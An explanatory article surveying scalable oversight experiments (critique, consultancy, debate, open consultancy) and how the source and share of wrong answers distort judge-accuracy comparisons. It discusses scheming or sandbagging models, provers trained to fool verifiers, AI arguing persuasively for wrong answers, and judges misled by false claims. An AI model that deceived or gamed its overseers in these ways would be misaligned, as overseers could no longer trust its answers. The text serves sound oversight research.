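# Adversarial and cooperative answer generators in comparisons of AI oversight methods

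## Oversight methods and where their test errors come from

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly by having people compare or score the models' answers, then pushing the models toward answers like the ones people preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters cannot, the same training rewards a model for sounding truthful whether or not it is.

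The proposed oversight methods use a strong model to help a weaker *judge*, the person or smaller model that has to decide whether an answer is right. The *answer generator* is the model or person whose answer is being judged. In critique, a model points out flaws in the answer. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and in debate, two models argue against each other in front of the judge. Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on where the wrong answers came from, which gets much less attention than the methods themselves.

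To test an oversight method, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Cotra's 2021 "sandwiching" design uses a model that is more capable than a non-expert judge but less capable than a group of experts, and treats the experts' verdict as the truth. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues simplified this design in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) by replacing the experts with the answer keys of existing question sets and the non-experts with weaker language models.

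Researchers have to design these tests so that judges don't already know the answers. Michael and colleagues asked about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and judges began 91 percent of the debates with 45 to 55 percent confidence in either answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, instead picked subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy after a debate with the accuracy of their earlier beliefs, to avoid crediting debate with what judges already knew.

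### One wrong answer under five methods

This section uses a programming task from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) as an example. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer tests whether the full path begins with "/safedir". This leaves a security hole, because "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins with the same characters but is in a different directory. McAleese and colleagues used the answer to illustrate critique. The descriptions of the other four methods below show what their published procedures would do with it. Where a method needs two candidate answers, the second is a hypothetical function that compares directories correctly.

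Under **critique**, the judge sees the task, the code and a list of comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. In one comment, the critic warns that a similarly named directory would get through. Other comments may be wrong, because critics also report bugs that do not exist, so the judge has to work out which are real. No one argues in the code's defense. The format varies a little between studies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) sampled eight critiques of a summary from a model and sorted them by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. Their labelers could adopt, edit or ignore each one.

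Under **consultancy**, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, the judge sees both functions and questions one consultant. The experimenter assigns the consultant one of the functions to defend, with a 50 percent chance of each. A consultant assigned the flawed function must argue that it is safe, perhaps by stressing that the code first converts the path to an absolute one, which is true but irrelevant. The judge hears no rebuttal and does not know whether the consultant was assigned the flawed function. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instead ran every question twice, once for each answer, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer in exactly half of the sessions. Kenton and colleagues did the same.

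**Open consultancy** lets the model choose which side to defend. ChatGPT wrote the faulty test of its own accord, so it would probably defend the test. The judge reads the same kind of one-sided transcript as before, but the consultant's side is now strong evidence about the correct answer if the model is usually right, whereas a randomly assigned side is no evidence at all. The judge can therefore reasonably defer to the consultant, accepting its answer without checking. The term comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), where training rewards the model for choosing and defending whatever the judge finds convincing. Kenton and colleagues did no such training. They selected the existing consultancy transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

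In **debate**, one debater argues for each function, and the judge reads both sides. The debater for the sound function can write out the "/safedir_old" path and ask the judge to compare the characters. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns, while the judge stated probabilities and chose when to stop. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds. In both versions, a debater always defends the flawed function, regardless of what the models would have answered on their own. Kenton and colleagues also tried an "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it.

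In **proposer-critic debate**, the two models don't have to argue opposite sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution and a critic declares whether it agrees. They then give two rounds of speeches, and within a round neither sees what the other is writing. The judge sees the task, the speeches and only that one solution, which it labels correct or incorrect. If the critic notices a flaw in the code, the exchange is much like a debate. But when the critic misses a flaw, two strong models both tell the judge that incorrect code is correct, which cannot happen when an experimenter assigns them opposite sides.

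### Where the wrong answers come from

A study's error source is the process that produced its wrong answers. ChatGPT's faulty path test is a *natural error*, a mistake by a generator that was trying to answer correctly. Elasky and colleagues also used natural errors. They gave models hard programming and logic problems and kept whatever answers the models produced. Natural errors are plentiful, but the experimenter often does not know exactly what is wrong with a given answer.

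An *inserted error* is a flaw deliberately added to an answer to test whether reviewers find it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The experimenter can then use the description to check whether a reviewer found that particular bug. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments check only the verdict, so a judge who rejects a bad answer for the wrong reason is still scored as correct.

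An *assigned wrong answer* is a false answer that the experimenter instructs a model to defend. The model usually did not make the mistake itself. In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues, the wrong answer is an incorrect option from a multiple-choice test, the one that human annotators had rated the best distractor. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, let a model defend its own answers in their main simulations and instruct it to defend a wrong one only in two added stress tests.

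A *wrong answer that a model chooses*, as in open consultancy, is a natural error with an argument attached if the model is trying to be right. In Roger's version, however, a model that training has rewarded for being convincing could choose the false side because it is easier to make convincing. A transcript alone would not show which had happened.

The remaining source of test errors is a model that has learned to give wrong answers. *FindTheFlaws* describes an example from Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who reward a "sneaky" prover for flawed solutions and train a smaller verifier to tell them from sound ones. A model may also learn to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Such a model leaves out the right answer but may not argue for the wrong one. These cases are the closest to the concern behind much of this research, that a capable model will work against its overseers.

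Some designs draw test errors from more than one source. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), expert models first answer each question independently. In the debate condition, experts then argue for fixed, opposing positions, while in a second condition they work through their disagreement together.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a "non-adversarial baseline" and later describe it as "explicitly adversarial in the dishonest case". Both descriptions are fair, because the consultant faces no opponent but works against the judge half of the time. It is easy to tell whether a method includes an opponent. But "adversarial" has three further meanings when applied to the errors, and these are harder to distinguish.

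"Adversarial" can mean that the generator intends to mislead. People who write a deceptive summary on request have this intent, and a prover rewarded in training for fooling a verifier also has it in the sense that matters here. ChatGPT did not intend to mislead when it wrote the faulty path test.

Test errors can also be selected for being hard to find. McAleese and colleagues gave their contractors access to a critic model and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug they inserted in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce the rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. This kind of selection works even when the generator is not trying to deceive, because a filter that keeps only the unintentional mistakes a checker misses will yield a hard set. Selection can also make errors easier to find. The natural bugs in the same study came from answers that a human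 rater had already marked down for a clear fault, and McAleese and colleagues note that people typically find these easier to spot than the inserted ones.

"Adversarial" can also mean that the generator argues for the error. A consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer does this, and so does a proposer that defends its code without knowing it has a bug. By contrast, when a contractor deliberately hides a bug and tests it against a critic, nobody argues for the bug. Finding a hidden flaw is a different task from resisting a good argument for a visible one, and there is little reason to expect a judge's skill at one to transfer to the other.

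### The studies side by side

| Study | Method | Error source | Share of wrong answers | Does anyone argue for the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Critique | Natural errors by a model and by people; flaws that people wrote to mislead | One third misleading by design, plus natural flaws in the rest | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | Critique | Inserted bugs; natural bugs that a rater had already caught | All, in both main test sets | No |
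| Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, debate | Assigned wrong answers | Half | Yes, under orders |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, debate | Assigned wrong answers | Half | Yes, under orders |
| Kenton and colleagues, assigned roles | Consultancy, debate | Assigned wrong answers | Half | Yes, under orders |
| Kenton and colleagues, open roles | Open consultancy, open debate | Wrong answers the model chooses | 12, 16 or 29 percent, by type of task | Yes, by choice |
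| Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation bias*, first study | Open consultancy, with or without arguments for both answers | Natural errors | One question in four | Usually, in conversation |
| Elasky and colleagues | Open consultancy, proposer-critic debate | Natural errors | Roughly 26 to 40 percent, going by the models' solo solve rates | Yes; the critic may join in |
| Zhang and colleagues, stress tests | One prover under questioning, close to consultancy | Assigned wrong answers | All | Yes, under orders |

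For debate, "half" means that one of the two answers before the judge is always wrong.

The critique studies use natural or inserted errors that nobody defends, while the best-known studies of consultancy and debate instruct a model to defend a wrong answer. Because method and error source vary together, readers can't attribute a difference in scores between the two groups to the method. If judges catch more wrong answers with a critic in one paper than with a consultant in another, the critic may well be the better aid, but the flaws may also have been easier to see, or the judges in the first paper may have had nobody arguing against their doubts. The share of wrong answers also differs between the groups, which alone can change a judge's accuracy.

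Saunders and colleagues are the main exception on the critique side. For each question they collected a summary from their model, an honest summary from a labeler, and a third from the same labeler with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. The writers of the misleading summaries recorded the intended flaw so that they could later check whether other labelers had found it. Critique has therefore been tested on deliberately deceptive answers since 2022. However, a misleading summary could not reply to a critique, whereas a consultant with a wrong answer can respond to every question with a new argument. Outside critique, the exceptions are Kenton and colleagues (with open roles), Recchia and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues, who let a model argue for answers it arrived at itself.

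Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Elasky and colleagues test consultancy and debate on the same proposer's answers. They also test a shortened debate without rebuttals, in which the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening position. This is very close to plain critique, so this one design tests critique and debate on the same natural errors. None of the studies in the table makes the same comparison with an adversarial generator.

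## How the source of errors changes a measured score

A judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Most comparisons of oversight methods combine both cases into accuracy, the fraction of verdicts that are correct.

### The accuracy formula

Let *e* be the error share, the fraction of judged answers that are wrong. Let *a* be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and *w* the false acceptance rate, the fraction of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Right answers make up 1 − *e* of the total, and the judge handles a fraction *a* of them correctly. Wrong answers make up *e*, and the judge handles 1 − *w* of them correctly. So

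accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *w*)

The oversight method affects the score through the rates *a* and *w*. The experimenter sets *e* by choosing the questions or assigning the answers, which determines how much each rate counts toward the score.

The numbers in this example are invented. Judges using method A accept nearly everything, and judges using method B are more selective. The last row shows a judge who always defers.

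| | *a* | *w* | Accuracy at *e* = 0.5 | Accuracy at *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.885 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Deference | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Method B scores higher when half the answers are wrong, and method A scores higher when a tenth are. If *e* is the fraction of answers that are wrong, A's advantage on right answers adds 0.15(1 − *e*) to its score relative to B's, and its disadvantage on wrong answers subtracts 0.30*e*. These amounts are equal at *e* = 1/3, where the ranking flips.

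Measured rates can produce the same flip. Elasky and colleagues recorded how judges' verdicts changed when the judges also saw a critic's opening statement. With a pair of Qwen models on programming problems, acceptance of right answers rose by 1.8 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones fell by 35.0. With a pair of Claude Opus models on logic puzzles, acceptance rose by 33.3 points for right answers and 8.5 for wrong ones. If these shifts were the same at every error share, the critic would add about 5 points of accuracy for the Qwen pair and 29 for the Opus pair at *e* = 0.1. At *e* = 0.5, it would add about 18 points for the Qwen pair and 12 for the Opus pair.

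One remedy is to average *a* and 1 − *w*. This average, called balanced accuracy, equals ordinary accuracy at *e* = 0.5. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between AI judges. In one of their cases, two judges checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, and 8.3 percent of the responses were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the acceptable responses. The second caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. The second judge had the higher ordinary accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A judge that flagged nothing would have had an ordinary accuracy of 0.917, higher than either.

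Accuracy rewards judges that default to one verdict, so Elasky and colleagues instead report macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying right answers and a score for identifying wrong ones. But Collot and colleagues point out that macro-F1 also changes with the error share. In the invented example, the ranking by macro-F1 also reverses, with B ahead by 0.70 to 0.58 at *e* = 0.5 and A ahead by 0.64 to 0.61 at *e* = 0.1. This isn't a problem when Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy on the same answers, but it makes their scores for different pairs of models hard to compare.

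Measured values of *a* and *w* can be close together. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions from a low-confidence subset, where human judgment matters most. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right (*a*) and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong (*w*), for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. The formula covers only verdicts on a given answer, so it doesn't measure whether participants can find a better one. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time.

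### Deference as a benchmark

A judge who defers accepts every answer, so *a* and *w* are both 1 and accuracy is 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0.1 that is 0.90, better than either invented method. A method beats deference only if its judges reject more wrong answers than right ones (*e*(1 − *w*) > (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)). Method A beats deference when more than one answer in seven is wrong, and method B when more than one in four is.

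*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes OpenTrust, a protocol that deliberately provides no oversight. The model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be right just as often. In the tests where Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its side, it chose the wrong answer 12, 16 and 29 percent of the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would score 0.88, 0.84 and 0.71. Real judges can score lower than they would by deferring. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues scored 0.71 with a model's help, while always deferring to the model would have scored 0.75.

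When an experimenter assigns the wrong answer half of the time, a judge who always accepts the model's assigned answer scores 0.50, so any method that beats guessing also beats deference. Such a study cannot show whether judges would have done better to trust the model's own answers. Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the even split. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference, the extra reward a model gets for arguing for the truth.

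Deference is useless as supervision, however accurate it is, because a deferring judge cannot tell a better generator from a worse one. If one generator is right 10 percentage points more often than another, the share of answers a judge accepts differs between them by 10 points multiplied by *a* − *w*, which Collot and colleagues call Youden's J. That difference is 2.5 points under method A, 4 under method B and zero under deference. The two kinds of mistake may also do unequal harm in training, although accuracy counts them equally. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

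### When two studies use different errors

Even studies with the same error share may not be comparable. In a second invented example, two studies both have *e* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.85, and the judge always knows which answer came from the generator. One study tests critique on natural errors and finds *w* = 0.30. The other tests debate on misleading errors, which are made to deceive the judge, and finds *w* = 0.40. Critique scores 0.775 and debate 0.725, so a reader of both papers would probably prefer critique.

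Suppose someone then runs critique on the misleading errors and finds *w* = 0.55. Its accuracy falls to 0.65, which puts it 7.5 points behind debate instead of 5 points ahead. Neither original study contained this value of *w*. Adjusting the error share would not have corrected the ranking, because critique leads by 0.10*e* in the comparison across studies for every value of *e*, while debate leads by 0.15*e* when both methods are tested on misleading errors.

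### Which way each difference pushes the score

| Difference between studies | Tends to flatter | Can reweighting by error share correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error share | Consultancy, especially open consultancy, when errors are rare; critique when they are common | Yes, if the study reports *a* and *w* |
| Difficulty of the errors | Whichever method faced the easier ones, often critique | No, though separate rates for each type of error help |
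| Persuasive argument for the error | Critique, when compared across studies; debate over consultancy, within a study | No |
| Selection against one judge or critic | Methods that do not rely on the critic used as the filter; any form of help, if the filter was an unaided judge | No |
| What the judge knows about the generator's reliability | Open consultancy, when the judge hears that the generator is usually right and it is | No |

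**Error share.** A method that makes judges readily accept answers, as a one-sided argument tends to do, scores well when errors are rare, while one that makes judges suspicious has the advantage when errors are common. The two main sets of buggy code that McAleese and colleagues used contain no right answers, so *e* = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − *w*. A critic that called every program buggy would get a perfect score on them. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues also had contractors rate each critique for imaginary bugs and trivial complaints.

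In debate over two assigned answers, if the judge picks the right answer with probability *p* and cannot tell which answer the generator prefers, then *a* is *p* and *w* is 1 − *p*. Accuracy is then *p* at every error share, provided the generator's mistakes are not on harder questions. Moving from an even split of right and wrong answers to mostly right answers therefore usually raises consultancy's score but does not change debate's.

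**Difficulty.** Obvious errors lower *w* under any method, so they make whichever method the experimenter tested on them look better. Critique gets this advantage when it is tested on natural bugs that a rater has already caught. Planted errors were harder in the study by McAleese and colleagues, but they can also be easier. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI conference papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34 percent did not fit the neighboring sentences and that 8 percent sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer might notice that such a passage reads awkwardly without understanding the mistake. The review systems also caught fewer contradictions the further these were from a paper's main claims.

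**Persuasive argument.** A persuasive defense of a wrong answer raises *w*. Comparisons across studies therefore favor critique, where usually nobody defends the error. Within a single study of assigned answers, the effect favors debate, because consultancy presents the bad argument without a rebuttal. A persuasive argument for a right answer also raises *a*, so the net effect depends on the error share. On logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that a proposer's one-sided explanation made judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

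**Selection.** Keeping only the errors that a particular critic missed makes a test set hardest for that critic. In an invented example, two critics each miss 35 percent of planted bugs. For each critic, half of the bugs are hard, with a 60 percent chance of being missed on any attempt, and half are easy, with a 10 percent chance. Bugs that are hard for one critic are no more likely to be hard for the other. The experimenter keeps every bug that the first critic misses at least once in three attempts, which retains 94 percent of its hard bugs and 27 percent of its easy ones. On a fresh attempt at the retained bugs, the first critic misses 49 percent and the second still misses 35 percent, although the two are equally good.

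Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a bias of this kind in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions. Stronger filters lowered nearly all scores. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did much worse. The filters also disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators disagreed, so doubtful answer keys may have caused part of the extra difficulty.

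McAleese and colleagues required contractors to produce bugs that a critic missed, and they replaced that critic twice. Many of the bugs were therefore selected against ChatGPT and many against an early version of their own critic, so a comparison between those two critics could be biased toward either one, depending on the mix. Selecting errors that fooled an unaided judge makes the judge's unaided score artificially low, so almost any form of help will look valuable.

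A judge who hears that the generator is usually right has good reason to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an answer, which raises both *a* and *w*. If the generator really is reliable, overall accuracy can rise even as the judge catches fewer errors, and this makes open consultancy look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was right most of the time.

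Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one response. Under its usual assumptions, the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with the invented methods A and B (1.12 and 1.09 on the model's scale). The methods differ in how readily the judge accepts answers, so they could be the same method with different instructions. This difference still affects balanced accuracy, which is 0.625 for A and 0.70 for B.

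The best evidence that people shift in this way comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that none was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be overstated.

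In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and knew what proportion to expect. When that proportion was 10 percent, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average, and taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. In a separate field experiment, the researchers kept the true proportion at 20 percent and changed only the proportion among the practice images on which workers got feedback. Raising it from 20 to 50 percent reduced misses. Beliefs about the error share can therefore change *w* while *e* stays the same. The participants in both experiments were labeling images rather than weighing arguments, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a judge reading a debate.

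What AI judges are told beforehand also affects their verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told AI judges that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a particular verdict. The judges could run code and inspect files, yet this one sentence overturned up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. For two of the four judges, most of these reversals came after the judge had checked the work and reached the right conclusion. False reports of success and of failure both had an effect, but reports of failure did more damage on four of the five datasets. Because the reports concerned a single piece of work rather than the generator's record, they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a reputation for reliability.

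### What reweighting can correct

If a study reports *a* and *w* separately, a reader can use the formula to compute accuracy at any error share. Overall accuracy alone is not enough for this, because a score of 0.70 at *e* = 0.5 could come from *a* = 0.80 and *w* = 0.40, or from *a* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.55. At *e* = 0.1, the first pair gives 0.78 and the second 0.90. The calculation assumes that judges would behave the same at the new error share. The results from Epping and colleagues make that doubtful whenever judges know the share or can infer it from feedback.

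Reweighting can also account for difficulty if the study sorts its errors into types and reports *w* for each. In the second invented example, if a fifth of the wrong answers were misleading and the rest natural, critique's overall *w* would be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.35. This works only if someone has measured both rates, so reweighting can't account for a type of error that the study left out.

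Medical researchers use the term "spectrum effect" when a diagnostic test's error rates depend on which patients are in the study. Most misdiagnoses happen near the borderline between ill and well, so a study that compares clearly ill patients with clearly healthy ones leaves out the hard cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that detects 97 percent of infections and clears 97 percent of uninfected people in a study of hospital patients. A doctor whose patients have a 10 percent infection rate could use these figures to calculate that a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection. In the general population, however, the test detects only 72 percent of infections and clears 92 percent of uninfected people, so the true chance is 50 percent.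 The doctor correctly adjusted for the infection rate, but that adjustment doesn't account for the change in the test's error rates.

Removing the other differences between studies also requires new data. To remove the effect of a persuasive argument, experimenters have to run critique, consultancy and debate on the same wrong answers, with a generator that is equally free to defend them under each method. To remove the effect of selection, they need either an unfiltered sample of errors or a filter model that plays no part in any of the methods. They should also give judges the same description of the generator's reliability under every method. Repeating the comparison with a different description would show how much the ranking of methods depends on it.

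## The argument over assigning answers or letting the model choose

If experimenters randomly assign a consultant one of two answers to defend, it argues for the wrong answer half the time, but if the model chooses, that share depends on the model. Fabien Roger's March 2024 post *Open consultancy* argues that letting the model choose is safe under the right training, though it seems risky when the model might be scheming (secretly working against its overseers). The post also argues that randomly assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline for testing debate.

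### Why a scheming model might choose the truth

Roger calls the version with randomly assigned sides regular consultancy. Its training is almost the same as that of open consultancy. In both, the judge estimates how likely the model's side is to be right, and that estimate is the model's reward. The two differ more after training. In regular consultancy, the model is still assigned a random side on each new question, and the judge's verdict on its argument decides the final answer. In open consultancy, the model picks a side, which becomes the final answer without a judge.

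Let *t* be how convincing the model's best argument for the true answer is, and *f* how convincing its best argument for the false answer is. If training has made the model seek the judge's approval, and it knows both *t* and *f*, it will choose the true answer whenever *t* is greater than *f*, even if it would otherwise prefer to deceive. Regular consultancy beats guessing only if *t* is greater than *f* and the judge knows roughly how convincing a correct argument should be.

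Roger allows one exception, when *t* equals *f*. A scheming model then loses nothing by always giving the false answer, while regular consultancy is still right half the time. He replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should flip a coin instead of using the AI, but that is less reassuring when nobody can tell which questions those are.

Training the judge as well creates a further problem. A judge that learned that the model usually picks the right side would come to accept everything, and the model would then get full reward for any answer. Roger proposes that the judge instead score each argument as if a coin flip had chosen the side. Developers would train it to do this by running regular consultancy, with randomly assigned answers, on similar questions whose correct answers are known.

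### The noisy model

Roger also claims that open consultancy can beat debate. His main illustration treats convincingness as mostly luck. In it, the convincingness of each argument is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for true arguments or −0.1 for false ones. True arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the standard deviation is five times the gap between the means.

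In debate, the judge hears one true and one false argument and picks the more convincing. The difference in their convincingness has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the true argument wins with probability Φ(0.2/1.41) ≈ 0.56, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. In regular consultancy, a judge who hears one argument and accepts it if its convincingness is above zero is right slightly less often, with probability Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54.

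The open consultant has to choose an answer before the outcome of either argument is known, so luck still affects its reward but no longer affects its answer. Its expected reward is 0.1 for arguing for the truth and −0.1 for arguing for the falsehood, so it always chooses the truth, and open consultancy is always right.

Roger lists three assumptions and calls them somewhat unrealistic: the noise in the two arguments is independent, the model cannot predict that noise, and hearing the arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is. The model must also know which answer is true, and the true answer must have an advantage on every question.

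The result is very sensitive to the second assumption. The noise includes a judge's fixed quirks, such as a preference for long answers, and a model can learn these. If the model predicts a fraction *r* of the variance of each argument's noise, it chooses the truth with probability Φ(0.2/√(2*r*)).

| Share of the noise variance the model foresees | Open consultancy is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
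| 1 percent | 92% |
| 10 percent | 67% |
| 50 percent | 58% |
| All | 56%, the same as debate |

If the model can predict a tenth of the noise, the advantage over debate shrinks by three quarters. The advantage would hold up better if truth had a larger edge. With means of 0.5 and −0.5, a model that predicts a tenth of the noise still chooses correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for debate.

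Roger gives two more cases in which open consultancy does better than debate. In one, the judge reads only Spanish and the model doesn't know this. Most of the quotations the model could offer are in other languages, so they leave the judge at 50 percent, and debate is barely better than guessing. An open consultant should still argue for the truth every time, in case the judge can read the evidence. This case also depends on the model not knowing something about the judge.

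The other case is a problem that takes a long calculation. A model with an assigned side has little reason to start calculating, because half the time the result will contradict that side. An open consultant can calculate first and then defend the answer it reaches. Roger gave a 70 percent chance that open consultancy would beat both regular consultancy and debate on QuALITY, which supplied the story questions in earlier debate studies. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, he gave a 50 percent chance to the version that reasons before choosing.

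### The case for an even split

A commenter who had worked on the earlier consultancy and debate experiments defended the even split in a reply under *Open consultancy*. The split was meant for comparing methods, and the commenter did not propose using consultancy that way in practice. With an even split, judges cannot score well by deferring, and any accuracy above 50 percent comes from the method.

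A judge who knows that the model is usually right also has less to learn from an oversight method. The judge lacks one bit of information when two answers are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits when the odds are 90 to 10. The scores of good and bad methods are then closer together, so experimenters need more questions to tell them apart.

The commenter also argued that a model can choose its side in debate, as it does in open consultancy. If developers use debate for training, the reward for winning will also shape which answer the model gives. The model would pick the answer most likely to win and then debate it against the runner-up. The commenter argued that this "open debate" is the fair comparison for open consultancy.

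Roger accepted that debate used this way gets the same benefits. In his noisy model, a model rewarded for winning debates would also choose the truth every time. His post includes a version of this, distilled debate, in which a model predicts who would win and the prediction becomes the answer. The 44-point gap between open consultancy and debate therefore comes from using a trained model's choice as the answer instead of a single noisy verdict, and it is little evidence about whether the judge should hear an opponent. Kenton and colleagues later compared untrained versions of the two open methods.

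Roger still thought the right baseline depended on the question. Regular consultancy is a useful "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work, but those looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with its best rival. This distinction seems right, and it means that a win for debate over regular consultancy can help show whether debate is working, but not whether it is the best way to use an untrusted expert.

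Another limitation of the even split is that a coin flip assigns wrong answers to easy questions as often as to hard ones, whereas a model's own mistakes cluster on questions it finds hard. The commenter acknowledged that the two methods might fail on different questions once models choose their answers, and that consultancy might catch up during training. They also suggested concentrating supervision on likely errors, which would bring the share of errors among supervised answers back toward one half. An even split is more realistic for those selected cases than for everyday use.

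### Whether truth convinces without an opponent

In a comment, Akbir Khan, the lead author of one of the earlier debate studies, rejected Roger's starting point of treating convincingness as a fixed property of an argument. He said the same argument can be more or less convincing depending on the method. In debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides must add up to 1, but in consultancy they don't have to, so a judge who hears each side alone could find both highly convincing.

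Khan gave the example of whether √3 is rational. He could write a plausible argument for either answer, and a non-expert who heard only one would probably accept it. Comparing the two arguments exposes the bad one. He therefore saw no reason to assume that *t* is greater than *f* in consultancy.

Random assignment limits the damage when false arguments are more persuasive than true ones. In an invented example, a judge accepts 60 percent of true arguments and 70 percent of false ones. Under regular consultancy, which assigns the consultant's answer at random, the judge is right 45 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3). An open consultant that maximizes approval always chooses the false answer, so the consultant is never right and the judge is right only 30 percent of the time.

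Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very smart AIs, and that he may have overstated its advantage over regular consultancy. But he still held that only experiments could show when interaction between arguments starts to matter. Debate needs a similar assumption about truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a compelling lie could beat the right answer in a debate about where to eat or which immigration policy is better.

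*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from human participants. Participants answered two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When the participant and the AI disagreed at the start, the AI persuaded the participant 81 percent of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 71 percent if it was arguing for the wrong one. These figures exclude conversations in which the AI's record in the experiment could have revealed whether it was right.

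The 10-point advantage came almost entirely from participants who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 17 points for people who were 90 percent sure of their first answer and about 1 point for people who were 50 percent sure. Judges in oversight experiments usually start out unsure, as nearly all the judges did in the study by Michael and colleagues. The 1-point estimate is therefore the relevant one, and it supports Khan.

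Some of the overall advantage also came from models abandoning their position, which they did in 8 percent of conversations when it was false and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Training for persuasion would probably stop this and so reduce the advantage. However, the conversations lasted at most five minutes and participants earned nothing extra for being right, so more careful judges might resist false arguments better.

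### What models learn from a judge's approval

In Roger's noisy model, even a tiny advantage for truth is enough, provided the AI can't learn the judge's quirks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The generator chose its own answer and wrote out a solution. Its reward was the fraction of eight judge votes that accepted the solution. This is open consultancy under another name, except that the answers were open-ended.

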